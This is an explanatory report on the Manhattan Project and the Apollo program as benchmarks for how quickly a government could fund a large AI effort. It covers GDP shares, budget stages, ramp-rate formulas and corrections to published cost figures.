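# Wartime and Megaproject Spending as Benchmarks for How Fast States Could Fund AI

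## How a spending surge is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialized chips in large buildings that use a great deal of electricity. If a government came to believe that AI would bring decisive economic or military returns, how quickly it could expand these systems would depend partly on how much it could spend and how soon.

Forecasters usually estimate how fast a state could fund AI by looking at past spending surges. The American cases they use are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs; the Apollo program, which landed astronauts on the Moon; the mobilization for the Second World War; and the rearmament that followed North Korea's invasion of South Korea in 1950. Other cases include the Soviet Union's long military effort and Western rearmament since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Forecasters measure how high spending rose in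 each case and how fast, then apply those figures to the present economy. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) uses this method to estimate the size of a hypothetical American AI project.

Comparing such cases takes some care because they come from different decades and from economies of very different sizes, and because the people who compiled the figures did not all count the same thing.

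### Share of GDP

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the market value of all the goods and services that an economy produces in a given period, usually a year. A program's share of GDP is its spending in a year divided by that year's GDP. A program that costs $50 billion a year in a $10 trillion economy has a share of 0.5%. Changes in a share are measured in percentage points, so a rise from 5% to 8% is three points, even though the share has grown by 60%.

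Spending can also be measured in inflation-adjusted dollars. An analyst divides each year's spending by a price index, so that a dollar buys roughly the same amount in every year. This works well for judging whether a budget has grown but badly for judging how hard a country is straining, and the two measures can rank the same pair of years in opposite order.

American military spending shows how the choice of measure can change which surge looks larger. According to the Department of Defense's *National Defense Budget Estimates for FY 2025* (2024), the department paid out $667 billion in fiscal year 1953, at the end of the Korean War, and $947 billion in fiscal year 2010, during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, both in 2025 dollars. The 2010 figure is about 42% larger. As a share of GDP, however, spending was 11.4% in 1953 and 4.5% in 2010, so the 1953 effort was about two and a half times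 as large. The economy had grown much faster than the military budget. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, puts real US economic growth from 1950 to 2023 at 3.1% a year, and at that rate an economy grows to more than five times its original size in 57 years.

For the question about AI, the share of GDP is the better measure. A state that needs to spend quickly is limited by how much of its labor, materials and borrowing it can pull away from other uses, and the share tracks that directly. AEI describes it as the economic burden of a program. The share also needs no price index, because spending and GDP are both in the money of the same year. This helps in comparisons across seven decades, because different indexes give different results. The Pentagon's index, which includes military pay, fuel and medical costs, would convert the 1953 budget into a different number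 of present-day dollars than an economy-wide index would. Comparisons between countries do not need an exchange rate either. Budget analysts use the share for similar reasons, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) typically measures deficits and debt as percentages of GDP when it compares them over time.

The share's weakness is that it changes with GDP, even if the budget stays the same. AEI cites Japan in 2020, where military spending fell by 1.2% but rose from 0.99% to 1.02% of GDP because the economy shrank by more. AEI therefore argues against using a share of GDP to set a minimum for military budgets, since the right minimum depends on threats, not the business cycle. But it accepts the share as a guide to the maximum an economy can bear, which is what the AI forecasters want to estimate.

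A share of GDP doesn't measure how much the money can buy. Chips cost about the same in large and small economies, so one percent of GDP buys many more of them in a large one. A forecaster who uses a historical share therefore has to convert it back into dollars, using the GDP of the country and year being forecast.

### From appropriation to outlay

"Spending" can refer to three different stages in the use of public money, which can be years apart in a fast buildup. American budget law has a precise name for each, and most other states make some similar distinction.

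The dollar starts as an appropriation, a law that permits the Army to commit money for tanks. The broader term is "budget authority", which covers appropriations and a few rarer kinds of permission. The White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026) explains that Congress votes on this authority and does not directly set how much agencies will pay out in the year. Congress generally grants authority for the whole cost of a large purchase up front, so if a batch of tanks will take four years to build, it approves the full cost in the first year. This "full funding" rule makes legislators consider the entire cost when they decide, and it keeps agencies from starting projects that a later Congress might decline to finish.

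Next, the White House budget office releases the money to the Army, which signs a contract with a manufacturer. Signing creates an obligation, a legal commitment to pay. CBO notes that agencies typically have one or several years to commit their funds before the authority to do so lapses, so some appropriated money is never obligated.

The outlay comes last, when the government pays. The manufacturer has to order steel, hire workers and build the tank, and most of the payments follow that work. The Department of Defense publishes its expected payment schedule. Of each new dollar for Army weapons and tracked combat vehicles, it expects to spend 4 cents in the first year, 32 in the second, 31 in the third, 21 in the fourth and the remaining 12 over the next four years. A government data center would probably resemble a military building more than a tank, and for Army construction the first-year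 figure is only 2 cents.

Totals for the whole government obscure how slowly some money is paid out. In the White House plan for fiscal year 2027, agencies would pay out 78% of new budget authority within the year, because most federal money goes to benefits such as Social Security and to interest on the debt, where the authority and the payment usually fall in the same year. Wages also move quickly, with only one to three weeks between obligation and payment. A crash program in AI would consist largely of construction and equipment, which are among the slowest parts of the budget to pay out.

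Because of these delays, appropriations, obligations and outlays peak in different years. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate this general pattern. Suppose that a legislature appropriates $100 billion for a new program in its first year, $200 billion in the second, and $100 billion a year after that. The agency commits 40% of each appropriation in the year it arrives and 60% the next year. It pays half of each contract one year after signing and the other half a year later.

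| Year | Appropriation ($bn) | Obligation ($bn) | Outlay ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | **200** | 140 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | **160** | 90 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | **150** |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 130 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Appropriations peak in year 2, obligations in year 3 and outlays in year 4. The peak falls at each stage, from $200 billion to $160 billion to $150 billion, because the delays spread one large appropriation over several years of contracts and payments. Department of Defense tables show the same order in the early 1950s, with the authority to commit money peaking in fiscal year 1952 and outlays in fiscal year 1953.

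Appropriations better show how fast a legislature can decide, while outlays more closely track how fast contractors build. Outlays are the natural series to divide by GDP, since GDP also measures activity in a particular year. Someone who took the size and date of the peak from the table's appropriations column and treated them as spending would report a $200 billion surge that peaked in year 2, when the agency had so far paid out only $20 billion.

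### Ramp speed

Two formulas describe how fast spending rose. Let B be spending in a base year before the surge, P spending in the peak year, and T the number of years between them. Then:

Annual multiple = (P / B)^(1/T)

Points per year = (peak share of GDP − base share of GDP) / T

The annual multiple is the constant factor by which spending would have to grow each year to go from B to P in T years. It equals (P/B)^(1/T), the T-th root of the ratio. If a country's military budget goes from 4% to 16% of GDP in two years, the ratio is 4 and the annual multiple is its square root, 2, so the share doubles each year on average. The share also rises by 12 percentage points, or 6 per year.

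B and P can be measured in dollars or as shares of GDP, but the two measures give different multiples. If GDP in current dollars was growing by 20% a year, the country above would have a multiple of 2.4 in dollars and 2 in shares. The extra 0.4 comes from inflation and economic growth, not the surge.

The larger problem with the multiple is that it exaggerates surges that start close to zero. A secret weapons project in a $10 trillion economy might begin with $1 million of research grants and cost $10 billion a year four years later. Its spending would have grown by a factor of 10,000, or an average of tenfold a year. By this measure it would have ramped up five times as fast as the rearming country, which doubled its effort each year. But the project would take only 0.1% of GDP at its peak, and its share would have risen by about 0.025 percentage points a year, compared with 6 in the rearming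 country. Relative to the size of its economy, the rearming country moved resources about 240 times as fast.

In such cases, the multiple also depends heavily on what is counted in the base. If a historian decides that an earlier set of laboratory contracts belonged to the project, and the base rises from $1 million to $100 million, the annual multiple drops from 10 to about 3.2, even though the peak is the same and the points per year barely change. If the base is zero, the multiple is undefined. Projecting a multiple from a tiny base forward also gives absurd results. Four more years of tenfold growth would take the project to $100 trillion a year, ten times the whole economy.

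The multiple is still useful for an activity that is already large, where growth depends on existing factories, suppliers and trained people. AI spending is in that position today, which is one reason to be wary of applying to it a growth rate from a program that began with a few grants.

Points per year also has faults. It barely distinguishes between small programs, which all score fractions of a point. Because it is an average, it can hide a rapid rise within the period. A country that gains 12 points over four years, for example, may have gained 9 of them in one. Both measures depend on the chosen start date. Counting from the shock that prompted the surge, rather than from the first new appropriation, gives a larger T and so a slower ramp.

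### Why published figures disagree

Two careful writers can report quite different numbers for the same surge, usually because they chose to count different things. Later writers then quote the numbers without explaining those choices.

One such choice is whether to count a program or the whole agency that runs it. Suppose a space agency spends $10 billion a year, $6 billion of it on a Moon landing, in an economy of $1 trillion. The landing takes 0.6% of GDP and the agency 1%. The lower figure may leave out laboratories, launch sites and staff that the landing shares with other projects, while the higher one includes unrelated work such as weather satellites. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), counts only Apollo, whereas Berg and Ho count all of NASA. Their peak shares differ partly for that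 reason.

The size of a surge also depends on whether it is measured by fiscal or calendar year. The American government's fiscal year now runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, while economic statistics usually follow the calendar year. Suppose a government in a $2 trillion economy spends $10 billion a quarter through December, then $30 billion a quarter from January. Spending in the new calendar year is $120 billion, or 6% of GDP. The fiscal year of the same name includes one quarter at the earlier rate, so its total is $100 billion, or 5%. The choice can also shift the timing by a year, because a crisis in November falls in the next year's fiscal year. For older American surges, the dates differ again, because the fiscal year began on July 1 until fiscal year 1977.

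The total is probably the most misleading figure. A project that costs $10 billion, $20 billion, $40 billion, $20 billion and $10 billion over five years costs $100 billion in total. In a $10 trillion economy, it takes 0.4% of GDP in its peak year and 0.2% in an average year. Dividing the total by a single year's GDP gives 1%, two and a half times the true peak. A program with modest annual spending over decades can also have a higher total than a short, intense one without ever straining the economy as much. In the Congressional Research Service comparison, the Manhattan Project and Apollo reached the same share of GDP in their peak years, although Apollo cost far more in total and ran for much longer.

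## The Manhattan Project, 1939 to 1946

### From research grants to construction

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, split uranium atoms. Physicists soon saw that a chain of such splittings might release enough energy for a bomb. Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt of this in August 1939, and Roosevelt appointed a small Uranium Committee in response that October. The committee's first spending, in February 1940, was $6,000 for experiments at Columbia University, according to *The Manhattan Project*, the Department of Energy's short official history (Gosling 2010).

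Funding stayed small for almost two years. By November 1941 the government had approved 16 research contracts totaling about $300,000. Many American physicists doubted that anyone could finish a bomb in time for the war. A British report in the summer of 1941 did much to change their minds. It estimated that about ten kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily, would make a bomb that an existing aircraft could carry. The bomb could perhaps be ready within two years, according to the report.

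Roosevelt then committed to the project in stages. In January 1942, a month after Pearl Harbor, he gave secret, tentative approval. In June he accepted a formal report that recommended building production plants, and the Army took charge of construction through a new unit, the Manhattan District. In September the Army gave command to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen building the Pentagon, and within two days he had moved to acquire the main site in Tennessee. On December 2 a team under Enrico Fermi in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction, and on December 28 Roosevelt gave final approval for full-scale plants.

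Gosling writes that no single decision created the project, which makes it hard to choose a triggering event. Spending peaked in 1944, five years after Einstein's letter, about two and a half years after tentative approval, and a year and a half after final approval.

The expected cost rose at each stage.

| Date | Amount | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| February 1940 | $6,000 | First government outlay |
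| November 1941 | about $300,000 | All research contracts so far |
| 1942 | about $148 million | Original estimate for 1942 to 1944 |
| December 1942 | about $500 million | Plan that Roosevelt approved |
| End of 1945 | $1.89 billion | Actual spending since 1942 |
| End of 1946 | $2.2 billion | Actual spending since 1942 |

The Congressional Research Service compares the final cost of $2.2 billion with the original estimate of $148 million, an almost fifteenfold increase. The comparison is a little unfair, because the estimate covered a period ending two years earlier and was made before any full-scale plant had been designed. But the December 1942 plan was also too low, by a factor of more than four, even though Roosevelt's advisers knew by then which plants they wanted to build. A forecast based on the approved budget would have missed most of the increase in spending.

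### What the money bought

Most of the money went into factories. The standard cost figures come from the official history that Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson wrote for the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the project's work. In *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein uses them to divide spending through 1945 by site, and into "plant" and "operations". The official history doesn't define those terms, but Wellerstein guesses that plant means construction and other one-off purchases, and operations means running costs such as wages and electricity.

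| Site or activity | Cost ($ million) | Share of total | Part spent on plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-25 uranium plant, Oak Ridge | 512 | 27% | 89% |
| Y-12 uranium plant, Oak Ridge | 478 | 25% | 63% |
| Rest of Oak Ridge | 199 | 11% | 62% |
| Hanford plutonium works | 390 | 21% | 87% |
| Uranium, graphite and other materials | 103 | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos laboratory | 74 | 4% | 50% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% | 91% |
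| Overhead and heavy water plants | 64 | 3% | 60% |
| **Total** | **1,890** | **100%** | **73%** |

Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, made the explosive material and accounted for 84% of spending. Los Alamos, New Mexico, where J. Robert Oppenheimer's scientists designed the bombs, accounted for 4%. The 73% for plant is probably only a rough guide to construction spending, because it includes 91% of the money for general research, most of which would normally go on salaries and supplies.

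Employment followed a similar pattern. The workforce peaked at nearly 130,000 in June 1944, which Wellerstein points out was almost one in every thousand Americans. About two-thirds were construction workers.

The Brookings Institution's *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* divides the total cost by the four bombs the project had produced by August 1945 and gets an average of $5 billion each, in 1996 dollars. That average is a poor estimate of what another bomb would have cost, because the government had mainly paid for a new industry whose plants could keep producing.

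### The peak year and its share of GDP

According to the Congressional Research Service, the project took 0.4% of GDP and 1% of federal outlays in its peak year. Those shares look right, but the date the Service gives for the peak, 1946, is almost certainly wrong.

The cumulative totals rule out calendar year 1946 as the peak year. If the project had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945 and $2.2 billion a year later, it spent about $0.3 billion in 1946. That was about 0.13% of that year's American GDP of roughly $228 billion, or a third of the supposed peak share.

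Fiscal year 1946 doesn't fit either, though it is a better candidate because it began in July 1945 and so included the last weeks of the war. A sum can be both 0.4% of GDP and 1% of federal outlays only if outlays are about 40% of GDP. Outlays were above 40% of GDP in fiscal years 1944 and 1945, but they had dropped to about a quarter by fiscal 1946, when the government was demobilizing.

The Brookings Institution and the data company Statista also put the spending peak earlier, Brookings in 1944 and Statista in the middle of that year. A peak in mid-1944 would have split the highest spending between two fiscal years, so the share for calendar 1944 may have been slightly higher than for either fiscal year.

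A share of 0.4% in 1944 would mean spending of about $0.9 billion, nearly half of the $1.89 billion the project had spent by the end of 1945. This is plausible. The project spent little of that total in 1942, when the Army was still choosing sites, so spending must have averaged about $0.6 billion a year over the next three years, or a little under 0.3% of GDP, and the peak year must have been above that average.

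Some published tallies give a much higher peak than 0.4% of GDP. *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, by the investor Tomasz Tunguz, lists the project at 0.9% of GDP in 1945 and describes its $36 billion cost, in 2025 dollars, as a single year's spending. Consumer prices rose about eighteenfold between 1945 and 2025, so $36 billion is about $2 billion in 1945 dollars, roughly the cost of the whole project. Even if the Army had spent its entire 1942 to 1945 total in 1944, the share would have been only 0.84%. The 0.4% figure is the better benchmark because the 0.9% figure divides the cost of the whole project by the GDP of 1945 alone.

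Annual spending on the Manhattan Project grew from about $300,000 in 1941 to $0.9 billion in 1944, or about 14-fold a year on average. As a share of GDP, it rose by only about 0.13 percentage points a year.

### How the Army found the money

Congress never openly debated the project during the war. The War Department paid for it from appropriations that Congress had passed under other headings, including a fund called "Expediting Production". Robert Patterson (1945), the Under Secretary of War, wrote in a memo that when this fund ran short, he and an Army general asked a House subcommittee for permission to move other War Department money into it. They explained in a closed session that the Manhattan District needed more money and that its work was of the most secret kind.

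Patterson also kept legislators away from the sites. He wrote that the department had refused one committee's request to see the works at Pasco, Washington, near Hanford. When Representative Albert Engel wanted to check stories of waste for himself, Patterson persuaded him to drop the idea, at least temporarily.

In February 1944, by Groves's account, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and two colleagues met three House leaders and told them that the project's money was for an atomic bomb. The ordinary members, who had to vote for the money, didn't know. According to the Congressional Research Service, congressional leaders gave the War Department essentially a "blank check" that month while they "remained completely in the dark" about the project, but the second part seems too strong given Groves's account.

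These arrangements nearly removed the first of the three budget stages. The Army didn't have to wait for a new appropriation from Congress for the bomb, because the War Department could redirect authority it already had. But this only worked because the United States was fighting a world war and military budgets were enormous. In 1944 the project was about 1% of federal outlays, so it was easy to hide. A $0.9 billion project would have been almost a tenth of the roughly $9.5 billion that the federal government spent in fiscal year 1940. The Brookings Institution estimates that the United States spent about three times as much on tanks as on the bomb.

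Factories had more military orders than they could fill, so the War Production Board, the agency that controlled wartime industry, made them handle orders by priority. Every important order carried a rating, and a well-funded buyer with a poor rating could wait months for steel or pumps.

In July 1942 the Army gave the project AA-3, an ordinary priority rating for war construction. The Manhattan District (1947) explains in its official history that a higher rating would have attracted attention. Instead, from September 26, 1942, the District could attach AAA, a special top rating, to individual orders that would otherwise have been late. In June 1943 the War Production Board also let it buy machine tools without the usual review. The project's general rating rose to AA-2X in March 1943 and to AA-1 in July 1944, around the time spending peaked.

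The Manhattan District concluded that the project could not have succeeded without its AAA priority rating. James Conant, the chemist and Harvard president who helped direct the research, called the rating one of the project's turning points in a 1965 interview published by the Nuclear Museum. Both were describing their own success, but wartime shortages make the claim believable.

Even with the top priority rating, the project could not get enough copper for the windings of the huge electromagnets at its Y-12 plant. The Treasury lent the Army about 14,000 tons of silver to use instead. Because the silver was a loan, its value doesn't appear in the project's costs, so the spending figures understate the resources the government put in.

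### Why the money was useful so quickly

The Army could spend quickly because, by late 1942, scientists had turned most of the problem into separate engineering jobs. Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235. The rest is mostly uranium-238, which is chemically almost identical and about 1% heavier. A bomb needed either nearly pure uranium-235 or plutonium, a new element that forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor. Physicists knew several ways to obtain each material in tiny amounts. The remaining question was whether anyone could build a plant to do so on a vastly greater scale, and a government could hire companies to work on that.

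Each route had its own engineering problem:

- Gaseous diffusion, the method at K-25, pumps a uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. The lighter molecules pass through slightly faster, so the gas becomes a little richer in uranium-235 at each stage.
- Electromagnetic separation, the method at Y-12, sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The field bends the path of lighter atoms more sharply, and a collector catches them separately.
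- The plutonium route, at Hanford, runs uranium through a reactor and then extracts the plutonium by chemistry, which is easier than separating two forms of one element. But it required building large reactors, which nobody had done.

No one could tell in 1942 which method would work first. The report that Roosevelt accepted in June listed four possible methods and recommended giving the most promising top priority and supplying materials to the others as the rest of the war effort allowed. Conant had warned in May that pursuing all the methods at once might cost $500 million. The government still paid for several at full scale. In November it dropped another separation method, the centrifuge, and decided to build the main plants before completing the usual pilot plants. Each decision saved time but risked wasting a large investment.

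Two of the bets came close to failing. Engineers spent most of 1943 and 1944 trying to make a barrier for K-25 that was fine enough and strong enough, while crews were already putting up the building. The Y-12 magnets short-circuited soon after they started in late 1943, and the manufacturer had to rebuild them. In 1944 Groves added a third uranium plant, S-50, which used a simpler heat-based method that the Navy had been developing. That summer, tests at Los Alamos showed that the planned plutonium bomb would not work, and Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around a different design, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium.

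The rival uranium plants ended up working in sequence. S-50 slightly enriched the uranium, K-25 enriched it further, and Y-12 brought it to bomb grade. None of them could have produced enough material alone by the summer of 1945. The project had funded several methods in case some failed, and this also allowed Groves to combine them.

This speed was expensive. K-25 improved so much after the war that the Army shut down most of Y-12 by the end of 1946. Y-12 had cost $478 million, a quarter of all spending through 1945, and its main wartime product was the uranium for one bomb. The heavy water plants cost $27 million and, as Wellerstein notes, were a backup in case graphite failed in the Hanford reactors, which it didn't. Judged by cost, these were poor investments, but Groves was trying to finish before the war ended.

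### Whether money was the limit

Small budgets probably slowed the work before 1942. Fermi and Szilard needed tons of very pure graphite and uranium, and a committee that released $6,000 at a time could not give them much. The government could easily have afforded more, but it lacked confidence that a bomb was possible in time, and Roosevelt increased funding as the scientific evidence improved. Extra money in 1940 might have produced that evidence sooner, but the Army could not have used a billion dollars then because it had no plant design.

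From 1943 on, there is little sign that lack of money slowed the project. Groves could get more when he needed it, and the main delays came from equipment such as barriers and magnets. The project also competed with the rest of the war economy for skilled workers and scarce materials, and a priority rating helped more with getting these than a larger budget did. Wellerstein reports a calculation by the physicist Cameron Reed that the project used about 0.9% of the electricity generated in the country, more than twice the project's share of GDP. A popular claim is that Oak Ridge alone used one-seventh.

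A larger budget might have produced a bomb in 1944 if Groves had started S-50 a year earlier or ordered more spare capacity. Paying for spare capacity did save months at Hanford. The first large reactor there shut itself down within a day or so of reaching significant power in September 1944, because a by-product of the reaction was absorbing neutrons. DuPont, which built the reactor, had insisted on room for about 500 more fuel channels than the physicists thought necessary, and loading those channels with uranium overcame the problem.

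But extra spending helped only because engineers knew where to put it. The researchers John-Clark Levin and Matthijs Maas later tried to define this condition for AI. The project's open-ended funding also depended on success. In March 1945 James Byrnes, the director of war mobilization, warned Roosevelt that the project had cost nearly $2 billion with no assurance yet that it would produce a bomb, and that failure would bring relentless investigation. He suggested that outside scientists review the work. Four months later, the Army tested the first bomb in New Mexico.

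## The Apollo program, 1957 to 1973

The Apollo program landed twelve astronauts on the Moon between 1969 and 1972. In its peak year it took about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project had, but its spending was public. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), the civilian agency that ran Apollo, had to ask Congress for money every year and could not hide the cost in a wartime military budget.

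### From Sputnik to Kennedy's request

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans took it as a military warning, because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. A Senate subcommittee under Lyndon Johnson opened hearings in November and called for more spending on missiles and space. President Dwight Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA in July 1958, and the agency opened that October.

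NASA started with people who already knew much of the work. It absorbed an older aeronautics agency with 8,000 employees (Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt, 1976, *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968*), then took over a laboratory in California and the Army's rocket team under Wernher von Braun. That team had about 5,000 people and had already begun the Saturn rockets that Apollo would use.

Sputnik alone did not make NASA a large agency. NASA's appropriation for fiscal year 1961 was still under $1 billion, because the White House budget office had rejected the agency's plans for a program to follow Mercury, which was meant to put the first American into space.

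The big increase came after another Soviet success on April 12, 1961, when Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Later that month, President John F. Kennedy asked whether the United States had a chance of beating the Soviets to the Moon. NASA could quickly answer yes because it had been considering a lunar landing since 1959, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*. On May 25, Kennedy asked Congress to commit to a landing before the end of the decade.

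### NASA's budget, year by year

In the table below, bold marks an amount at least twice as large as the year before.

| Fiscal year | Appropriation ($ million) | Outlays ($ million) | Outlays as share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 331 | 146 | 0.03% |
| 1960 | 524 | **401** | 0.08% |
| 1961 | 964 | 744 | 0.14% |
| 1962 | 1,825 | 1,257 | 0.22% |
| 1963 | **3,674** | **2,552** | 0.43% |
| 1964 | 5,100 | 4,171 | 0.65% |
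| 1965 | 5,250 | 5,093 | 0.74% |
| 1966 | 5,175 | 5,933 | 0.79% |
| 1967 | 4,968 | 5,426 | 0.67% |
| 1968 | 4,589 | 4,724 | 0.55% |
| 1969 | 3,991 | 4,251 | 0.45% |
| 1970 | 3,746 | 3,752 | 0.37% |

Van Nimmen and colleagues compiled the budget figures through 1968. The last two appropriations come from the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*. GDP comes from the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*, as do the last two outlay figures, which are in its agency tables.

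Fiscal year 1962 began only five weeks after Kennedy's speech, so the 1963 budget was the first that the White House prepared with the Moon landing as the goal. Fiscal year 1963 was also the only year in which both appropriations and outlays doubled. Outlays more than doubled in 1960 too, but from a very small base, and NASA had existed for only nine months of fiscal year 1959. The tables in Van Nimmen and colleagues show that appropriations grew by 58% in 1960, 84% in 1961, 89% in 1962, 101% in 1963 and 39% in 1964. These figures don't support their statement that the program doubled in size in each of its first five years.

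From 1961 to 1966, outlays grew about 50% a year on average. As a share of GDP, they rose by 0.13 percentage points a year, the same pace as spending on the Manhattan Project.

NASA's appropriations peaked in fiscal year 1965 and its outlays a year later. The delay was much longer for construction. Congress appropriated the most for NASA's buildings and launch sites in 1963, $776 million, but NASA's payments for them peaked in 1966, at $572 million. By then Congress was appropriating only $60 million a year for them.

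### The 0.4% and 0.8% figures

The Congressional Research Service puts Apollo's peak at 0.4% of GDP, while Berg and Ho use 0.8% for all of NASA. Both are about right for fiscal year 1966, when GDP was $752.9 billion:

Apollo: $2.97 billion / $752.9 billion = 0.39%

NASA: $5.93 billion / $752.9 billion = 0.79%

Apollo's share of the federal budget also differs from NASA's. The Service puts Apollo at 2.2% of federal outlays in the peak year, which implies about 4.4% for NASA.

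The Service's report puts NASA's total funding for 1966 too low, at $4.5 billion, which would be only 0.6% of GDP. *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* (Dreier, 2019) traces the error to a NASA table whose "NASA Total" column covers only the research and development account. Casey Dreier is the head of space policy at the Planetary Society, a nonprofit that promotes space exploration. In 1966 Congress appropriated $4.53 billion for research and development, $0.58 billion for administration and $0.06 billion for construction, or $5.18 billion in all.

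Outlays were higher still, at $5.93 billion, because NASA was also paying for work under earlier appropriations. About two-thirds of the difference was construction. These choices give several possible shares for the same year:

| What is counted, fiscal year 1966 | Amount ($ billion) | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo, direct costs only | 2.97 | 0.39% |
| Apollo, with estimated overhead | 3.7 | 0.49% |
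| NASA research and development account | 4.5 | 0.60% |
| All NASA appropriations | 5.18 | 0.69% |
| All NASA outlays | 5.93 | 0.79% |

The $2.97 billion also comes from the research and development account, so it excludes launch sites and the salaries of NASA's own staff. The estimate with overhead adds these costs, which by Dreier's count increased Apollo's direct costs by about a quarter over the whole program. If the same proportion held in 1966, Apollo cost about $3.7 billion that year. Van Nimmen and colleagues write that Apollo was never more than 60% of NASA's effort. Taking 60% of the agency's 1966 outlays gives nearly the same result, 0.47% of GDP.

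About 0.5% is therefore probably the best benchmark for a single project with a fixed goal. The 0.8% figure fairly measures the country's total spending on civilian space and aeronautics.

### The total cost

Estimates of Apollo's total cost differ for similar reasons. The most common figure, $19.4 billion for fiscal years 1960 to 1973, comes from NASA's published budget tables and covers only direct costs such as rockets, spacecraft and mission operations. Dreier examined the budgets NASA submitted to Congress and found mistakes even in this total. For example, the tables show no spending on the Saturn I rocket before fiscal year 1964, although it first flew in 1961.

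With such corrections, Dreier puts direct costs at $20.6 billion. Facilities, salaries and other overhead add $5.2 billion, for a total of $25.8 billion. NASA told Congress in 1973 that Apollo had cost $25.4 billion, within 2% of Dreier's total. Dreier counted generously, including Saturn work from before Apollo began. But the total with overhead is still a better guide than direct costs alone to what a government would have to pay for a similar program, because Apollo could not have flown without launch pads and the staff to run them. The total rises to $28 billion with the robotic probes that mapped the Moon and Gemini, in which astronauts practiced docking and other maneuvers in Earth orbit.

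The conversion to present-day money matters more than any of these choices. Dreier's spreadsheet *Project Apollo 1960 - 1973* converts the $25.8 billion to $298 billion in 2024 dollars, using a NASA price index for aerospace projects. But spending the same share of GDP in 2020 would have taken $655 billion, more than twice as much.

Congress seems to have known roughly what Apollo would cost from the start. According to *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program*, a web page that draws on Piers Bizony's biography of NASA administrator James Webb, Webb's staff first estimated $10 billion in 1961. Webb objected that they had assumed everything would work, and they raised the estimate to $13 billion. Webb then told Congress that Apollo would cost more than $20 billion. If the story is accurate, the final cost was at most about 30% above that figure, whereas the Manhattan Project cost more than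 four times its approved plan.

### What the money bought

A Saturn V, a three-stage rocket, sent three astronauts toward the Moon. They traveled in the command and service module, which stayed in lunar orbit while two of them went down to the surface in the lunar module. The Planetary Society breaks down the cost of these and the rest of the program as follows:

| Component | Cost ($ billion) | Share of total |
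|---|---|---|
| Saturn V rockets | 6.6 | 26% |
| Other Saturn rockets and engine development | 2.8 | 11% |
| Command and service modules | 3.8 | 15% |
| Lunar modules | 2.4 | 9% |
| Other spacecraft costs | 1.9 | 7% |
| Development and operations | 3.1 | 12% |
| Facilities, salaries and overhead | 5.2 | 20% |
| **Total** | **25.8** | **100%** |

NASA spent only about 8% of its money on construction in its first decade, whereas the Manhattan Project had spent most of its money on plants. NASA's construction was still large in absolute terms, including $898 million for the Kennedy Space Center in Florida and $266 million for a site in Mississippi where engineers tested rocket stages. Most of the agency's other spending went to companies to design, build and test new kinds of machines, including rockets that NASA would use only once each.

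By fiscal year 1962, 90% of NASA's spending went to outside suppliers. North American built the command and service module, Grumman built the lunar module, and Boeing, North American and Douglas each built one stage of the Saturn V. These companies already made military aircraft or missiles, so NASA was expanding an existing industry, whereas the Manhattan Project had to create one.

Van Nimmen and colleagues count 46,700 people working for NASA and its contractors in 1960 and 411,000 in 1965, the peak year, when about 377,000 worked for contractors. The 1965 total was roughly two in every thousand Americans, about double the Manhattan Project's share of the population, though it includes people who worked on programs other than Apollo. The number of scientists and engineers grew from 10,800 in 1960 to 91,700 in 1966. Finding and organizing so many skilled people in six years was probably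 harder than getting the money, and NASA could do it partly because the aerospace industry already employed engineers with the right experience.

### Why spending peaked three years before the landing

Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon on July 20, 1969, but NASA's outlays had peaked in fiscal year 1966 and its workforce in 1965. These early peaks were largely normal for a development project. Engineers have to design a rocket, build its factories and test stands, and fire its engines many times before anyone can fly on it. Once the design works, building and flying another copy costs much less.

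The Saturn V budget followed this pattern. NASA committed $1.18 billion to the rocket in fiscal year 1966 and $0.53 billion in 1969. Mission operating costs rose over the same period, but by less than the Saturn V budget fell. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, estimates that Apollo had cost about $290 billion, in 2025 dollars, by the first landing. The whole program cost $309 billion in the same dollars, or $338 billion with Gemini and the robotic probes, so NASA had spent at least 85% of the money by the time it achieved the goal.

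The Planetary Society argues that the program succeeded partly because it got money early, which let engineers solve hard problems before those problems delayed everything else. This is plausible, but an early peak in spending doesn't prove that a program was funded well, because spending would also peak early if the legislature lost interest halfway through.

Apollo's falling costs only partly explain the fall in NASA's budget. Congress and the White House could have held the agency's total budget steady and used the savings from Apollo to pay for a space station or a base on the Moon, but they chose to shrink the agency. By June 30, 1969, three weeks before the Moon landing, NASA's annual appropriation had fallen 24% from its peak, or about a third after adjusting for inflation.

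### What sustained Apollo, and why support faded

Apollo is the clearest example of a large technology surge that depended on a military rivalry but not on a war. The Congressional Research Service argues that early Soviet successes made the American public feel threatened, and that Apollo answered this threat with a single, specific goal. By contrast, federal energy research after the 1973 oil embargo had several conflicting goals and peaked at only 0.1% of GDP. A Moon landing also needed no private customers, and everyone would know whether it had succeeded. Delay clearly risked letting the Soviets land first.

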